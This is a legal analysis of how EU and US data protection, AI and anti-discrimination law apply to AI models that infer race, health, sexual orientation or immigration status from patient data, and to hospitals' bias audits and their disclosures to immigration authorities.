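Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declarations didn't mention sexual orientation, but readers could deduce it from the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing data that allow such a deduction counts as processing special-category data.

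The court held that Article 9 applies equally broadly to data "revealing" ethnic origin or religion and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, although "concerning" could imply a more direct link. It reached this view partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and partly because a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of protecting sensitive information.

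Later rulings extended this to uncertain and mistaken guesses. In a 2023 case involving Meta (C-252/21), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In a 2024 case about online pharmacy orders (C-21/23), it treated the orders as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. A company that guesses patients' ethnicity therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its guesses are often wrong.

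The Lithuanian ruling changes less for medical records than for other data, because a diagnosis or an X-ray is already health data. Anyone who runs a classifier on identifiable medical records in the EU needs an exception before inferring anything. The ruling matters more for a list of surnames and addresses, which is enough to estimate race with BISG. The court did not say how weak a clue can be and still "reveal" a trait, so the ruling, read literally, could cover almost any list of names.

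An early draft of the European Commission's plan to amend the GDPR would have limited special categories to data that "directly reveals" a trait. This would have removed protection from inferences, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. The Commission dropped the change from its final proposal, as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. The proposal still included a new exception that would let sensitive data remain in an AI system where removing it would take disproportionate effort. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that this would weaken protection for inferred data too. The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and they still have to agree a text with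 the European Parliament.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits. The Act defines biometric data as data produced by technically processing a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, and gives facial images and fingerprints as examples. It is unclear whether the ban covers a classifier that infers race from chest X-rays, but it probably does not cover one that infers race from nursing notes.

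HIPAA treats an inferred trait much like a recorded one. If a hospital's software infers that a patient is undocumented and stores the inference in her file, it is protected health information, just as her address is. HIPAA has no separate category for race or immigration status, so it gives them no special protection, whether they are recorded or inferred.

HIPAA's protection ends when the hospital de-identifies the data. One accepted method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and all but the first three digits of most postcodes, provided the hospital doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Race, preferred language and country of birth are not among the 18. The hospital can then share or sell the records without asking patients, and HIPAA doesn't stop the buyer from inferring which patients are migrants. It also doesn't stop a buyer outside the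 healthcare system from working out the patients' names, although a contract might. Under the GDPR, data remain personal as long as someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person.

The GDPR and HIPAA both leave gaps in protecting immigration status. Neither immigration status nor nationality is on the GDPR's list of special categories of data. Inferring that a patient was born in Eritrea may well reveal her ethnic origin, which is on the list, but inferring only that she is undocumented probably doesn't. If someone infers that she is undocumented from rent payments or phone locations instead of health data, the GDPR's ordinary rules apply, but its stricter rules for special categories may not. In the United States, HIPAA does not cover a data broker who makes the same inference from the same data.

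### Testing a model for bias

Fairness audits need group labels, but the GDPR restricts some of the most useful ones. This conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law is the background to Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which let developers of "high-risk" AI systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses this provision.

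The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package of amendments, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a in July 2026. The new article gives the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI systems. Each must meet six conditions, shown here for a hospital that wants to compare an X-ray model's errors across ethnic groups.

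| Condition | What it would mean for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | It has to show that it needs real patients' ethnicity |
| Technical limits on re-use, with up-to-date security such as pseudonyms | The audit file holds codes in place of names |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff can open the file |
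| No other party receives or sees the data | It can't send the file to the model's developer |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends | A later audit may need a new file |
| A written explanation of why the data were strictly necessary | It has to justify the audit before a regulator asks |

Hospitals usually hold the information on patients' ethnicity, but the old permission covered only developers. The change was useful because a hospital can now run the test itself and tell the developer the error rates, without breaking the ban on passing data to others. The same ban could obstruct an audit that links patients to a resettlement agency's list of refugees, because the agency is another party. The hospital might need a different legal basis for such an audit.

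According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in a joint opinion of January 2026 that such processing continue to be allowed only when strictly necessary, and that the law clearly limit its scope. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" but allows far more organisations than before to do it.

The permission already applies, but developers of high-risk systems do not yet have to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. The Omnibus postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage. For AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, which includes much diagnostic software, it postponed the duty from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

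Even then, the new requirements won't apply to many older models. A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An X-ray model launched in July 2028 could therefore stay exempt for years. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and this deadline may cover some public hospitals. The Commission can also relax specific requirements where medical-device law already gives equal protection, and has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

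American hospitals need no comparable permission, because HIPAA lets them use their own patients' data to assess the quality of care. That would ordinarily cover comparing a model's errors by patients' recorded race.

Under Article 4a, hospitals decide whether to test for bias. The article states that the wider permission "does not create any obligation" to do so. A hospital that never compares a model's errors across ethnic groups does not breach Article 4a, however large the differences are. A hospital that has never recorded who is a refugee also gains little from permission to use that information.

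### Discriminating through a model

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The government's online edition of the rule, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), defines these as any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that this includes paper flowcharts for triage. Software that only schedules staff would fall outside the definition.

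The rule bars hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, national origin, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. These two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. A company that sells a model but receives no federal health funding has no duties under the rule, so a hospital may be responsible for software it can't inspect.

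The duty to search for risky tools depends on a tool's inputs, but evidence shows that a tool can be racially biased without using race as an input. The duty clearly covers the old kidney formula, which used race. It would also cover the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but only because that algorithm used age and sex. A hospital that checked just those two traits would miss the racial bias. An X-ray network that receives only the image has no input that measures race in the ordinary sense, although its embeddings may encode race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that network, but the hospital has no clear duty to check it for bias.

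Much of the rule has survived a court challenge. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. On 1 June 2026, HHS notified hospitals that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, national origin, age and disability. The section on decision tools was still in the regulations in July.

HHS's promise to enforce the rule is weak evidence that a hospital with a biased model would face a penalty. In 2025 the American College of Radiology warned its members that HHS's intentions had become less clear after the department reorganised and took down several online compliance guides. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group without any intent to discriminate. Most of the bias found in clinical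 models is of this kind. Patients probably can't sue over such bias themselves, because Section 1557 is enforced through older civil rights laws, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the one that covers race.

EU law is stricter on this point. Its 2000 directive on racial equality covers healthcare and prohibits "indirect discrimination", meaning a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. A European patient would not have to show that anyone intended the cost algorithm to harm her. She would still need evidence of the disadvantage, and many European hospitals don't record ethnicity.

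Neither system directly protects people from discrimination based on immigration status. The American rule requires a qualified person to check machine translations of critical text, and it defines national origin broadly enough to include ancestry and language. But a model that gave worse advice about undocumented patients, whatever their nationality, might not break the rule. The EU directive expressly excludes differences in treatment based on nationality or on the legal status of people from outside the EU.

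### Recording and sharing immigration status

Some American states want hospitals to ask about immigration status. A 2023 Florida law requires every hospital that accepts Medicaid to ask the question on its admission or registration forms. The form must also tell patients that their answer will not affect their care or lead to a report to immigration authorities. Hospitals send the state quarterly totals of patients who said they were lawfully present, said they were not, or declined to answer. The law bars the state from requiring patients' names. A 2024 executive order by the governor of Texas set up a similar data collection that also includes the cost of care.

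Totals without names are much less dangerous than the Medicaid files that CMS gave to ICE. But each completed form is an individual record, and the Florida statute does not require hospitals to delete it or store it separately. The assurance on the form doesn't bind a federal court, which could still order a hospital to hand over the form. Patients can avoid creating that record by declining to answer, if they know they're allowed to.

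In 2025, California added immigration status and place of birth to the information its medical privacy law protects. HIPAA allows stricter state laws like this one, but they cannot override a valid federal court order.

HIPAA lets hospitals share data with law enforcement on several grounds. A hospital may comply with a court order or a judge's warrant. It may also answer an agency's own written demand if the information is relevant, the request is limited, and de-identified data would not be enough. It may disclose a short list of facts, without any order, to help officers find a suspect, fugitive, witness or missing person. The list includes the patient's address and place of birth, but not immigration status or diagnoses.

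HIPAA's definition of a law enforcement official includes people who investigate civil violations, so ICE officers qualify. A patient who has overstayed a visa may not count as a "suspect" under HIPAA's law enforcement exceptions, since overstaying is normally a civil matter. These exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it, so a hospital can refuse unless a court or another law compels it to disclose. An ICE warrant signed by an immigration officer instead of a judge does not by itself oblige a hospital to hand over records. A receptionist who doesn't know this could still lawfully reveal a patient's address in some cases.

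HIPAA generally stops applying once the data reach an agency or company it doesn't cover. Any further limits must come from other laws, a contract or a judge, as in the Medicaid case.

The EU's European Health Data Space, created by a 2025 regulation, will let researchers, companies and public bodies apply to re-use health records for purposes such as research, policy-making and training medical algorithms. Most of the rules on re-use apply from March 2029. Applicants will need a permit for a stated purpose, will work on the data inside a secure computing environment, and may take out only results that contain no personal data. The regulation forbids them to re-identify patients or to use the data for decisions that harm a person or group. Patients can opt out of re-use, although countries may make exceptions for some public purposes.

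Under these rules, an agency could not lawfully obtain a research permit and then use the records to identify migrants for deportation. But a researcher with a permit could have a legitimate reason to train a model that infers migrant status, for example to study access to care. The regulation does not make clear whether a trained model, which may expose some of the patients in its training data, counts as a result without personal data.

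The Health Data Space also governs only data obtained through it. National law still determines when an immigration authority can get a patient's details directly. In Germany, public bodies must generally report people they learn are in the country unlawfully. Medical confidentiality protects emergency patients, but a patient who asks the welfare office to pay for a planned operation risks being reported.
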